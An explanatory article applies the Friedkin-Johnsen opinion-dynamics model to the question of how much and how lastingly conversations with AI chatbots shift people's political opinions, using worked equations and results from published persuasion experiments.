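# Stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model and the long-run effect of AI persuasion

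## The question and the Friedkin-Johnsen model

The Friedkin-Johnsen model describes mathematically how people change one another's opinions. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen introduced it in 1990. Each person holds an opinion, expressed as a number, and repeatedly revises it by averaging the opinions around them. Earlier models did this too, but Friedkin and Johnsen added a fixed weight on a prior opinion, which pulls the person partway back to it at every revision. This weight is the person's stubbornness.

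Stubbornness is relevant to how much chatbots can change people's opinions, and for how long. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults talk with language models instructed to argue for a set position on a political issue. Conversations averaged about nine minutes, and a single conversation with one of the strongest models of the time moved agreement by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 0–100 scale. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained for GPT-4o, one of those models. Support for election candidates moves less, by about 2–3 points according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and roughly a third of that shift lasted a month.

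A shift of ten points in nine minutes suggests that opinions are easy to move, but the partial return within a month suggests that people are attached to what they thought before. We can't tell from either result where an opinion ends up if the person keeps talking to the chatbot. If every conversation added another ten points, five of them would move someone from 40 to 90. But if the person returned most of the way to their old opinion before each new conversation, years of conversations might move them little further than the first. The Friedkin-Johnsen model shows which assumptions lead to which outcome. Researchers have begun to use it this way. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), for example, builds on a model with innate opinions and stubbornness to study how the long-run average opinion shifts when AI alters the opinions people express.

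### Opinion averaging and why it ends in agreement

The starting point is an older model that bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Every person i in a group gives some weight to the opinion of every person j, possibly zero. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights, including the one on their own current opinion, add up to 1. At each step everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average:

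x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions at step t, and W is the table (matrix) of weights, with one row per person. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the idea to the psychologist John French, who in 1956 wanted to measure a person's power over a group. DeGroot instead wanted a way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates into one.

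Suppose Anna's opinion starts at 20 and Ben's at 80. At each step, Anna puts a quarter of her weight on her own opinion and three quarters on Ben's, while Ben splits his weight evenly between the two. After one step Anna is at 65 and Ben at 50. After two they are at 53.75 and 57.5, and they eventually converge to 56. The distance between them shrinks to a quarter of its previous size at each step, from 60 to 15 to 3.75.

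Something like this happens in almost any group. A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the range of opinions never widens, and it keeps shrinking as long as people go on hearing each other. There are exceptions, such as two people who each fully adopt the other's opinion and so swap opinions forever. But Proskurnikov and Tempo show that a group always reaches consensus if everyone keeps some weight on their own opinion and at least one person's opinion reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

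Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, points out that two people who influence each other end in exact agreement however much weight they put on their own current opinions, as long as it is less than 100%. If someone puts 99% of the weight on their own current opinion, agreement just takes longer.

That is a poor description of real communities, which can stay divided for generations. In 1964 Robert Abelson studied a broad class of such models, found that nearly all of them led to universal agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions found in studies of communities. Some models produce these divisions by letting people stop listening to those whose opinions are too far from their own. Friedkin and Johnsen's model produces them without changing who listens to whom.

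### The Friedkin-Johnsen update

In Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, outside conditions form a person's first opinion and then go on acting at every later step, alongside the influence of other people. The 1990 paper uses one common weight for the whole group. Later versions let each person have their own, and the update then looks like this:

x(t+1) = Θs + (I−Θ)W x(t)

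The list s holds each person's anchor, the prior opinion they are repeatedly drawn back to. Θ is a diagonal matrix with each person's stubbornness θ, a number between 0 and 1, on its diagonal. I is the identity matrix, so the diagonal of I−Θ holds the remaining weights, 1−θ. W is the same table of listening weights as before. Each person's new opinion is θ × their anchor + (1−θ) × the weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own current one. With θ = 0 the person is a DeGroot averager, and with θ = 1 they never leave their anchor. In the usual setup people start at their anchors, so x(0) = s.

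Now give Anna a stubbornness of 0.6 and Ben 0.4. (These values, and the listening weights above, come from a two-person example in Friedkin's 2015 article.) The first step is:

- Anna: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 80) = 12 + 26 = 38
- Ben: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80) = 32 + 30 = 62

The second step takes Anna back to 34.4 and leaves Ben at 62. The third gives 34.0 and 60.9. They settle at 33.3 and 60, almost 27 points apart, although each keeps listening to the other. Anna overshoots at first because she initially responds to Ben's starting opinion of 80, which later moves some way toward hers.

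The resting point is the equilibrium, the set of opinions that the update leaves unchanged. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) and solving gives

x(∞) = (I−(I−Θ)W)⁻¹Θs

where the exponent −1 is the matrix version of division. Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues (2019), in *From classical to modern opinion dynamics*, derive it by writing the update out step by step. After t steps the opinions have two components. One is the starting opinions, multiplied t times by (I−Θ)W. The other is a sum of contributions from the anchors, one for each step so far. When everyone is at least somewhat stubborn, each multiplication loses some weight, because the rows of (I−Θ)W add up to less than 1. The starting opinions fade to nothing and the anchor contributions add up like a geometric series. What remains is a weighted average of the anchors: Anna's final opinion is seven ninths her own anchor and two ninths Ben's.

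Proskurnikov and Tempo prove that opinions settle at this single equilibrium, wherever they start, exactly when every person either is at least slightly stubborn or is influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is. In a group where everyone influences everyone else, one slightly stubborn member is enough. People who are neither stubborn nor influenced by anyone stubborn keep averaging opinions as in the DeGroot model.

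The starting opinions x(0) do not appear in the formula. This normally goes unnoticed because they are the same as the anchors. It becomes important when something, such as a chatbot conversation, pushes opinions away from the anchors for a while and then stops.

### A persuader that never updates

A persuader here is an agent that argues for a position a and never changes it. Noorazar and colleagues call such an agent "fully stubborn", compare it to a source of propaganda, and call it "media" only if it has a direct link to everybody. A chatbot instructed to argue one side fits the description fairly well. It may concede a point, but the user's arguments don't change the position it argues for.

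In the DeGroot model, everyone a lone persuader reaches ends up at a, even if they give it very little weight, because it is the only participant whose opinion never changes. Any lasting limit on its influence must therefore come from something other than low weight, such as the anchor in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

For one person and one persuader the model shrinks to a single line:

x(t+1) = θs + (1−θ)[(1−p)x(t) + pa], starting at x(0) = s

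The person gives a share θ of the weight to the anchor. Of the remaining 1−θ, a share p (the persuader weight) goes to the persuader and the rest to the person's own current opinion. The gap, G, is the distance a−s between the persuader's position and the anchor. Friedkin and Johnsen treated this case in 1990 as a pair in which one member is immune to influence. They found that the other member's total change is a constant proportion of the gap, and noted that experimental researchers had long used such a rule, called the "linear discrepancy model".

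If the anchor is 40, the persuader is at 90, θ = 0.5 and p = 0.4, then after one step the person is at 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90) = 50. These values were chosen to produce a first-step shift of ten points, about the size Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and are not estimates.

This person holds on to their own view in two ways that are easy to confuse. Weight on the current opinion slows change, while weight on the anchor pulls the person back even after they have moved. Someone with no anchor and a very small p may look immovable over a few weeks but still be moving toward 90. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that work in Friedkin and Johnsen's tradition often sets a person's stubbornness equal to the weight on their own current opinion. The tutorial drops that condition, and the one-person version above does too.

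Papers also differ in notation. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) and *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) use θ for stubbornness, as above, while *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (2026) uses a. Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for susceptibility, which is 1−θ, and so do Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) in *Opinion Dynamics*. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) calls susceptibility "openness" and writes it as s. So a value of 0.8 can describe a very stubborn person or an easily swayed one. Even the tutorial contains an error on this point. It states in one place that zero susceptibility turns the model into DeGroot's, when by its own equation that takes a susceptibility of 1. The safest check is to set the symbol to zero and see whether the anchor or the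 other people drop out of the equation.

### What the anchor may stand for

The mathematics only needs s to be a constant. What it represents is a separate matter, and the literature has more than one reading.

The anchor is usually the person's initial opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo explain this choice by arguing that circumstances before the discussion formed that opinion, so it reflects the person's history. On this reading, the pull toward the anchor comes from memory and conviction.

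The anchor can also be a constant outside influence. This is closer to the wording of the 1990 paper, where external conditions keep acting at every step. Proskurnikov and Tempo explicitly allow the anchor to come from the media and to differ from a person's initial opinion. Someone who hears a chatbot argue for 90 but keeps reading the same newspaper and watching the same channel is under two constant influences, and θ measures the strength of the older one. The anchor and the persuader play the same role in the one-person equation, because each is a fixed number with a fixed weight.

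Shirzadi and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which the anchor is a private, innate opinion and x is the opinion the person expresses. A persuader could then change what people say without changing what they privately think. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because a survey answer is an expressed opinion.

The calculation is the same whether the anchor represents a conviction or a news diet, as long as it stays fixed, but the interpretation affects how plausible a fixed anchor is. A conviction might wear down under repeated argument, and a news diet can change if the person chooses different sources or the chatbot starts to replace them.

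### Three meanings of "long run"

People who ask about the long-run effect of AI persuasion can have different situations in mind. Under constant exposure, the persuader is present at every step and the opinion approaches an equilibrium. After a single exposure, the long-run effect is whatever change in opinion remains once the persuader has gone. Under repeated exposure, the opinion has time to slide back between conversations.

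The table follows the same person (anchor 40, persuader at 90, θ = 0.5, p = 0.4) through all three. When the persuader is silent, p is zero, so the persuader's share of the weight goes back to the person's current opinion. In the last row, the persuader speaks at every third step, starting with the first.

| Opinion after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exposure | 40 | 50 | 53 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
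| One exposure, then silence | 40 | 50 | 45 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| Exposure every third step | 40 | 50 | 45 | 42.5 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 42.7 |

All three rows agree at step 1, when a survey right after the conversation would measure opinion. Under constant exposure, the opinion then moves somewhat further but levels off well short of 90. The effect of a single exposure fades completely, which fits poorly with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Under spaced exposures, the opinion ends up moving back and forth between about 43 and 51.

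The anchor stays at 40 throughout the table, but models of a series of discussions often let it change. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* describes a "concatenated" version in which people start each new discussion with the opinions they held at the end of the last one.

The model also doesn't specify how long a step lasts. Friedkin and Johnsen only require that the process divides into periods, which need not be equally long. A step could be one reply from the chatbot, a whole conversation or a week of conversations. If a step is one reply, a nine-minute conversation contains several steps, and the ten-point shift measured at the end may be most of the shift to equilibrium. If a step is the whole conversation, the ten points are only the shift from the first step.

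## How far constant persuasion can move a stubborn person

After the first step, how much further constant exposure can move someone depends on their stubbornness θ and the persuader weight p. A few lines of algebra give the answer for one person who hears one persuader at every step.

### From the first step to the limit

The person's opinion follows the one-line equation from before:

x(t+1) = θs + (1−θ)[(1−p)x(t) + pa]

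It is easier to track the shift away from the anchor, y(t) = x(t) − s, which starts at zero. Writing x(t) as s + y(t), and the persuader's position a as s + G, turns the equation into

s + y(t+1) = θs + (1−θ)[s + (1−p)y(t) + pG]

On the right, the anchor s has a total weight of θ + (1−θ) = 1, so it cancels against the s on the left:

y(t+1) = (1−θ)(1−p)y(t) + (1−θ)pG

The last term is a push of constant size that arrives at every step. The term before it is the part of the earlier shift that survives. At the first step there is no earlier shift, so the first-step shift is just the push:

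y(1) = (1−θ)pG

Let r = (1−θ)(1−p) stand for the share that survives from one step to the next. At the second step the person keeps r times the first shift and receives the same push again, which makes y(2) = (1 + r) × (1−θ)pG. Each further step adds another power of r, so after n steps

y(n) = (1−θ)pG × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = (1−θ)pG × (1−rⁿ)/(1−r)

As long as θ or p is above zero, r is below 1 and rⁿ shrinks toward nothing. Multiplying out 1−r gives θ + (1−θ)p, so the equilibrium shift is

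y(∞) = (1−θ)pG / (θ + (1−θ)p)

Dividing this by the first-step shift leaves the multiplier, 1/(θ + (1−θ)p).

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, apply the same equation to a reader of a personalised news feed. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and every article takes one of the two extreme positions. In one simulation the reader starts at 0.30 and gives a weight of 0.15 to that initial opinion, 0.70 to their current opinion and 0.15 to the latest article. An unbroken run of +1 articles would move this reader to 0.405 after the first article and eventually to 0.65, so the total shift would be 3.3 times the first shift. In the simulation, 95% of the time the feed shows an article from whichever side has earned more clicks, and when that side is +1 the reader's opinion is often around 0.65.

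A random walk gives the same formula without summing a series. *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2024) describes the Friedkin-Johnsen equilibrium as the average result of a random walk that eventually stops. With one person and one persuader, each draw ends the walk at the anchor with probability θ, ends it at the persuader with probability (1−θ)p, and otherwise leads to another draw. The share of walks that end at the persuader is (1−θ)p/(θ + (1−θ)p), which is also the fraction of the gap that the person eventually crosses. The multiplier is the average number of draws per walk.

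The ratio between the weight on the anchor and the weight on the persuader determines the limit of the person's opinion. Weight on the current opinion only increases the number of updates needed to approach that limit.

### Two ceilings on the long-run shift

The equilibrium shift can never exceed (1−θ)G. A share θ of the person's opinion always comes from the anchor, so even if the rest came entirely from the persuader, the opinion would move only 1−θ of the way across the gap. No persuader can therefore move someone with θ = 0.5 more than halfway, however long it keeps arguing.

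The equilibrium shift also can't exceed the first-step shift divided by θ, because the denominator θ + (1−θ)p is at least θ. This ceiling is the lower of the two whenever p is smaller than θ, and it is more practical because it can be calculated without knowing the gap or p. If a first step moves someone ten points and their stubbornness is 0.5, constant exposure can't move them more than 20 points in total.

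The reason for this ceiling is easier to see with the update in another form:

x(t+1) = x(t) + (1−θ)p(a − x(t)) + θ(s − x(t))

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) models each belief update of simulated language-model agents as a move toward the latest message plus a move back toward the initial stance. As the opinion approaches the persuader, the forward move shrinks because less distance remains, and the backward move grows. With an initial stance of 40, a persuader at 100, θ = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the opinion moves 12 points forward and none back in the first step, then 9.6 forward and 6 back in the second. It settles at 57.1, where both moves are about 8.6 points. Since the forward move never exceeds its initial 12 points, and the backward move is θ times the shift from the initial stance, the two must balance before the shift reaches 12/0.5 = 24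 points.

Other persuaders with fixed opinions can reduce the shift further. In their tutorial, Proskurnikov and Tempo call them "communication sources" and describe an older continuous-time model by Taylor in which each person can hear any number of them. Suppose the person in the last example also hears a second persuader who argues for 0 and gets the same weight as the one at 100. The person's opinion then settles at 44.4 instead of 57.1.

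While the persuader keeps talking, the long-run shift is at least as large as the first one, however stubborn the person is. The denominator θ + (1−θ)p is a weighted average of 1 and p, so it is at most 1 and the multiplier is at least 1. The multiplier equals 1 when p = 1, because a person who gives no weight to their current opinion reaches the limit in one step. In every other case where the persuader has any effect, the opinion keeps moving in the same direction by ever smaller amounts. The shift can shrink only if something changes, such as the persuader falling silent.

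Both ceilings also apply only if θ stays the same. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) studies a manipulator who changes people's stubbornness but not their innate opinions. In the example above, raising p from 0.4 to 1 would increase the equilibrium shift from 17.1 to 30 points. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.2, with p still at 0.4, would increase it to 36.9. Weakening someone's attachment to their old view can therefore shift their opinion more than getting all of their remaining attention.

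### Four people with the same first shift

Clara, David, Elena and Felix all have an anchor of 40 and hear a persuader at 100, so the gap is 60. They differ in how they divide their weight. The table shows how many points each person has shifted after a number of steps.

| Person | θ | p | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.75 | 0.8 | 12 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
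| David | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Elena | 0.2 | 0.25 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.5 | 27.7 | 29.8 | 30 |
| Felix | 0 | 0.2 | 12 | 21.6 | 29.3 | 40.3 | 53.6 | 60 |

Clara is very attached to her anchor but gives most of her remaining weight to the persuader. Felix has no attachment to his anchor but changes his mind slowly. A survey after the first step would find all four at 52.

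This happens because the first-step shift depends on θ and p only through (1−θ)p, which is 0.2 for everyone in the table. Any θ between 0 and 0.8 can produce the same 12 points if p equals 0.2/(1−θ). The equilibrium shift is 12/(θ + 0.2), so a first-step shift of 12 points can lead to any long-run shift from 12 points (at θ = 0.8) to the entire 60-point gap (at θ = 0).

One measurement after one step can't reveal the limit. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. Testing persuaders at different positions wouldn't help either, because all four people move by a fifth of the gap at the first step, however large the gap is.

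Another measurement after a second step of exposure would separate them. Clara moves another 0.6 points, David 3.6, Elena 7.2 and Felix 9.6, and dividing each number by 12 gives that person's r. However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors. If Elena's second reading is one point too low or too high, her estimated limit would be about 25 or 38 points instead of 30.

The differences between the limits matter most when people have to take a side. Suppose everyone above 50 supports a policy and everyone below opposes it. After one step, a persuader at 100 has won over anyone whose anchor is above 37.5, whether they weigh things like Clara or like Felix. In the long run, the threshold would fall only to 36.7 if everyone were like Clara, so the persuader would gain almost no further supporters. It would fall to 30 if everyone were like David, and to 0 if everyone were like Elena, in which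 case practically the whole population would end up in favour. Rossi and colleagues compare the weight on the articles with the weight on the initial opinion to derive a condition for when a reader's opinion ends up on the feed's side of the midpoint, and that condition carries over to this case.

### How quickly an opinion settles

Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the equilibrium by r. Clara's r is 0.05, so she covers 95% of her total shift in one step. David needs 3 steps to cover the same share of his, Elena 6 and Felix 14.

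The multiplier equals 1/(1−r), so the more slowly people settle, the larger their total shift is relative to their first step. Suppose someone gives 0.05 of their weight to the anchor and 0.02 to the persuader. The ratio is the same as David's 0.5 to 0.2, so the long-run shift is also 17.1 points. But the first step moves this person only 1.2 points, and covering 95% of the shift takes 42 steps. An experimenter who measured only the first step might well conclude that the persuader has little effect.

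Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Opinion Control*, calculate how quickly a single persuader wins over a group of DeGroot averagers, who have no anchors. If everyone gives the persuader a weight of at least ω, then after t steps everyone's distance from the persuader's position is at most (1−ω)ᵗ times the length of the scale. With ω = 0.2, everyone is within one point of the persuader on a 0–100 scale after 21 steps. David, who has an anchor, stops 43 points short however long the persuasion continues.

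The multiplier also depends on how much exposure counts as one step. If a single conversation contains three of David's steps, the shift measured at the end is 16.7 points, and further exposure adds less than half a point. Taylor's continuous-time model has no steps. Its limit is still a weighted average of the fixed positions, but the size of the first measured shift depends on how long exposure has lasted. The multiplier is therefore of little use unless we know which measurement it applies to.

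### What happens if the persuader moderates its position

So far the persuader has argued for 100. All the shifts in the formulas are proportional to the gap, so a persuader that argues for 70 instead has half the effect. David would move 6 points at the first step and 8.6 in total.

Moderation can increase a persuader's effect only if it makes people listen more, which in the model means a higher p. Suppose a persuader moves from 100 to 80. David's p has to rise from 0.4 to 0.6 to match the old first-step shift, and to 0.75 to match the old equilibrium shift. If it rises to 0.7, the moderate persuader shifts David more after one step (14 points instead of 12) but less in the long run (16.5 instead of 17.1). A developer who compared the two versions after one step would pick the one with the smaller lasting effect. At 70, no increase in p can match the old equilibrium shift, because the shift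 can't exceed (1−θ)G, which is then only 15 points.

A persuader that can itself be persuaded has even less influence. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) compares media sources that keep their position with sources that update like everyone else. When a source updates, influence in this model is equally strong in both directions, so the sum of all opinions at equilibrium, including the source's, equals the sum of the anchors. Take one person with an anchor of 40 who gives equal weight to it and to a source at 100. If the source never updates, the person ends up at 70. If it does, the person ends up at 60 and the source at 80. Even if they gave each other unlimited weight, they would only meet at 70. A chatbot that never updates does not lose influence in this way.

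Another strategy is to stay just ahead of the listener and move on as they move. Let d be the lead that the persuader keeps over the person's current opinion. The shift then follows

y(t+1) = (1−θ)(y(t) + pd)

and settles at (1−θ)pd/θ. With a lead of 10 points, David stops after moving only 4. He is then at 44 and the persuader at 54, and his anchor pulls him back as much as the persuader draws him forward. To get him to 57.1 the lead has to be 43 points, which puts the persuader at 100 again. In fact no sequence of positions up to 100 can beat arguing for 100 from the start, because David's next opinion is always higher when the persuader's position is higher. Felix has no anchor, so a 10-point lead moves him 2 points at every step until the persuader reaches the end of the scale. That is still slower than arguing for 100 throughout.

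The result is different if people ignore positions that are too far from their own. Hegselmann and colleagues also analyse this case, using the bounded confidence model, in which each person averages only the opinions within a certain distance (15% of the scale in their main example). With that limit, a person at 40 ignores a persuader at 100. A persuader at 55 moves them to 47.5, one at 62.5 then moves them to 55, and after six such steps they are at 85. Hegselmann and colleagues prove that a persuader can lead a whole group to a target in this way, given enough time.

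But the people in that model have no anchor. An anchor combined with limited tolerance limits persuasion much more than an anchor alone. If David also ignored everyone more than 15 points away, the persuader's lead over him could never exceed 15 points, and his opinion would shift by no more than 6. Elena's would shift by no more than 15 and Clara's by no more than 4.

It is less clear that distance itself makes people resist. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014), experiments did not confirm early social psychologists' proposal that persuasion backfires when a message falls into a person's "latitude of rejection". Persuasion backfires more often when the message contains insults or when people have already stated their view in public. A moderate persuader might therefore do better because it is more polite, or because people like it more.

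A field experiment on Twitter gives some support to the idea that the relationship matters. Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020), in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, set up automated accounts that 1,336 users with anti-immigration views chose to follow. One account posted pro-immigration tweets for three months. Another posted anti-immigration tweets in the first month, expressed doubts in the second and argued for immigration in the third. Both accounts also liked the tweets of a random half of their followers. The researchers measured hostility by counting how many of the followers' tweets contained the word "illegals".

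In the second month, among people who received likes, the share was 0.16% for followers of the gradual account and 0.39% for followers of the arguing account. Without likes, the gradual account had no advantage, with 0.29% against 0.25% for the arguing account. The share was 0.21% for followers of a control account that posted nothing.

The gradual approach with likes did significantly better than the other three treatments, but not significantly better than the silent control account. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that gradual persuasion can avoid a backlash than that it changes minds. Word use is also only a rough indicator of opinion. Two of the treatments, arguing with likes and the gradual approach without likes, made followers use the word more than the control group did. The one-person model can't reproduce this backlash with any values of θ and p, because its weights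 are never negative, so a persuader can only draw people toward the position it argues for.

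## What an experiment with one conversation measures

Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot once and state their opinion right before and right after. Treating the change as the first-step shift and multiplying it to get the long-run effect only works if a conversation corresponds to one step of the model and people's answers reflect their opinions.

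### The standard design and its results

Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual procedure in their 2025 experiments, which involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 0–100 scale and explained their view in writing. The treatment group then had the persuasive conversation. They had to take at least two turns, could take up to ten, and took seven on average. Afterwards they rated the same statements again.

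A person's answers before and after the conversation can differ even if the persuader has no effect, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice and thinking about an issue for ten minutes can change a view. A control group therefore answers the same questions without a persuasive conversation. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the difference between the groups' average final opinions is the immediate effect. In the model, the control group corresponds to people who hear no persuader and stay at their anchors.

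The immediate effect was 9.4 points on average, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, these two effects were 15.9 and 26.5 points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, which would be about 10 points if the standard deviation were 28 points.

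In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked participants in three countries to place themselves on a scale from 0 (for one leading election candidate) to 100 (for the other). Participants then talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two. Afterwards, the average preferences of people who had talked to opposing chatbots differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Instructing the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence reduced the differences to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

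Each of these numbers is the difference between two groups whose persuaders argued for opposite sides. If both persuaders were equally effective, each accounts for half the difference, so the ten points in Canada correspond to about five points against a neutral control group. In the *Peer Review File* for the article, Lin and colleagues suggest that the US effect was smaller because voters had already heard so much about Donald Trump, and to a lesser extent Kamala Harris, that more facts made little difference.

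*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Relative to that group, the AI persuaders moved opinions by 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, they moved opinions by 9.7 points.

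### Two experiments with less movement

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, concluded instead that people's opinions barely shifted. They recruited 266 US adults, some of whom debated a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that argued against their initial view. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.87 after a debate with a standard chatbot and 0.93 after a debate with one that had personal information about the participant, compared with 0.75 in the control group. Neither difference from the control group was statistically significant.

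But people in this control group read a statement that opposed their view and could search the web for more, so the comparison only shows what a conversation adds to a written argument. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the same thing in 2025 and found that a conversation moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5. A five-point scale spans four units, so the differences Jiang and colleagues found are equivalent to 3 and 4.5 points out of 100. Their experiment was too small to detect effects of that size. For the standard chatbot, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +12 points.

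Jiang and colleagues also measured a different outcome, the average absolute change, which counts a move away from the chatbot's position the same as a move toward it. If one person goes from 3 to 4 and another from 3 to 2, the average absolute change is 1, although the average opinion is still 3.

Their chatbot also changed its position. The researchers had it rate its own agreement after the debate, and the rating had moved toward the participant by 1.2 points on the five-point scale, or by about 1.5 if the chatbot had personal information. A persuader that updates has less influence in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so this may have weakened the effect.

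In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, defending a side that the researchers assigned at random. Their opinions tended to shift slightly toward the side they were defending and away from their opponent's, except when they faced a version of GPT-4 that had personal information about them. Participants may have persuaded themselves more than GPT-4 persuaded them, because they spent about ten minutes making the case for their side while GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate.

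The table shows how much the comparisons differ. The last row converts the result for the standard chatbot to a 0–100 scale.

| Experiment | What the comparison group did | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| UK issues, 2025 | Had no persuasive conversation | 9.4 |
| UK issues, AI against human experts | Chatted about a non-political topic | 13.9 |
| US election | Talked to a chatbot for the other candidate | 2.9 |
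| Canadian election | Talked to a chatbot for the other candidate | 10.0 |
| Polish election | Talked to a chatbot for the other candidate | 9.9 |
| US debates, 2025 | Read an opposing statement | 3 (absolute change, not significant) |

Only the first two rows are close to what the model means by a shift away from the anchor.

### How many steps a conversation contains

If each chatbot reply is a step, r (the share of the earlier shift that survives each step) determines how close a seven-turn conversation comes to equilibrium. The table assumes an experiment measured an effect of 10 points after seven turns.

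| r per turn | Share of the equilibrium shift reached | Gain from seven more turns | Equilibrium shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | more than 99.9% | 0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.6 | 97% | 0.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 0.9 | 52% | 4.8 points | 19.2 points |

Comparing conversations with written messages gives a rough estimate of r. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a single message, and those with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. If the message is one step and the conversation is seven, the ratio of their effects is (1−r⁷)/(1−r). Setting this to 1.41 or 1.52 gives an r of about 0.29 or 0.34. If so, opinions have almost settled by the third or fourth turn, and a longer conversation of the same kind would add almost nothing. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive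 messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which would put r even lower.

The weak point is the assumption that one message has the same effect as one turn of a chat. A 200-word message can make the whole case at once, while the first reply in a chat may contain one argument and a question. If a message has the effect of several turns, r per turn is higher and opinions settle later.

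Jiang and colleagues had a language model label each point in the debates where a participant's stance changed, and found that such changes became rarer as the debate went on. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts this for an opinion approaching equilibrium. However, only some participants stayed for the later turns, and they may have been those least willing to change their minds. The same problem affects any comparison of short and long conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, because participants could stop whenever they liked after the second turn. A cleaner test would assign the number of turns at random.

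The number of turns may be the wrong unit. In one of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI persuaders to the length and speed of a human debater's messages. These conversations had about as many turns as those with unrestricted AI persuaders (6.4 against 6.5), but their effect was 4.2 points smaller. This reduced effect was about the same as that of the coached debaters. The limited AI persuaders made 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted ones.

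If each claim is a step, an effect of 9.7 points after 12 claims and 13.9 after 37 gives an r of about 0.91 per claim and an equilibrium shift of 14.3 points. The full-speed AI would have almost reached that limit. But Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a different curve, in which the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims and never levels off. It matched their results closely across 13 kinds of persuader. Through the same two points, it predicts about 18 points for a conversation with 110 claims, where the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts 14.3. The two curves are hard to tell apart within the experiments' range. More claims per turn could also mean a higher persuader weight p, which would raise the equilibrium.

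Even if opinions settle during a conversation, that may not be the equilibrium that matters in the long run. The chatbot may simply have run out of good arguments. And if the pull toward the anchor comes from newspapers and friends, it hardly acts during nine minutes at a computer and mostly begins after the conversation ends. It then makes more sense to treat the whole conversation as a single step, with a θ that describes what happens between conversations. The multiplier then describes the effect of hearing the chatbot every day, rather than the effect of talking to it for an hour instead of ten minutes.

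### The survey answer and the anchor

A survey answer corresponds most directly to x, the current opinion, and doesn't show whether s, the anchor, has also moved. Suppose David, whose anchor is 40 in the earlier example, answers 52 after a conversation. His anchor may still be at 40, in which case his opinion will drift back once the chatbot is silent, or it may also have moved to 52, in which case his opinion will stay there. We need a later measurement to distinguish these cases.

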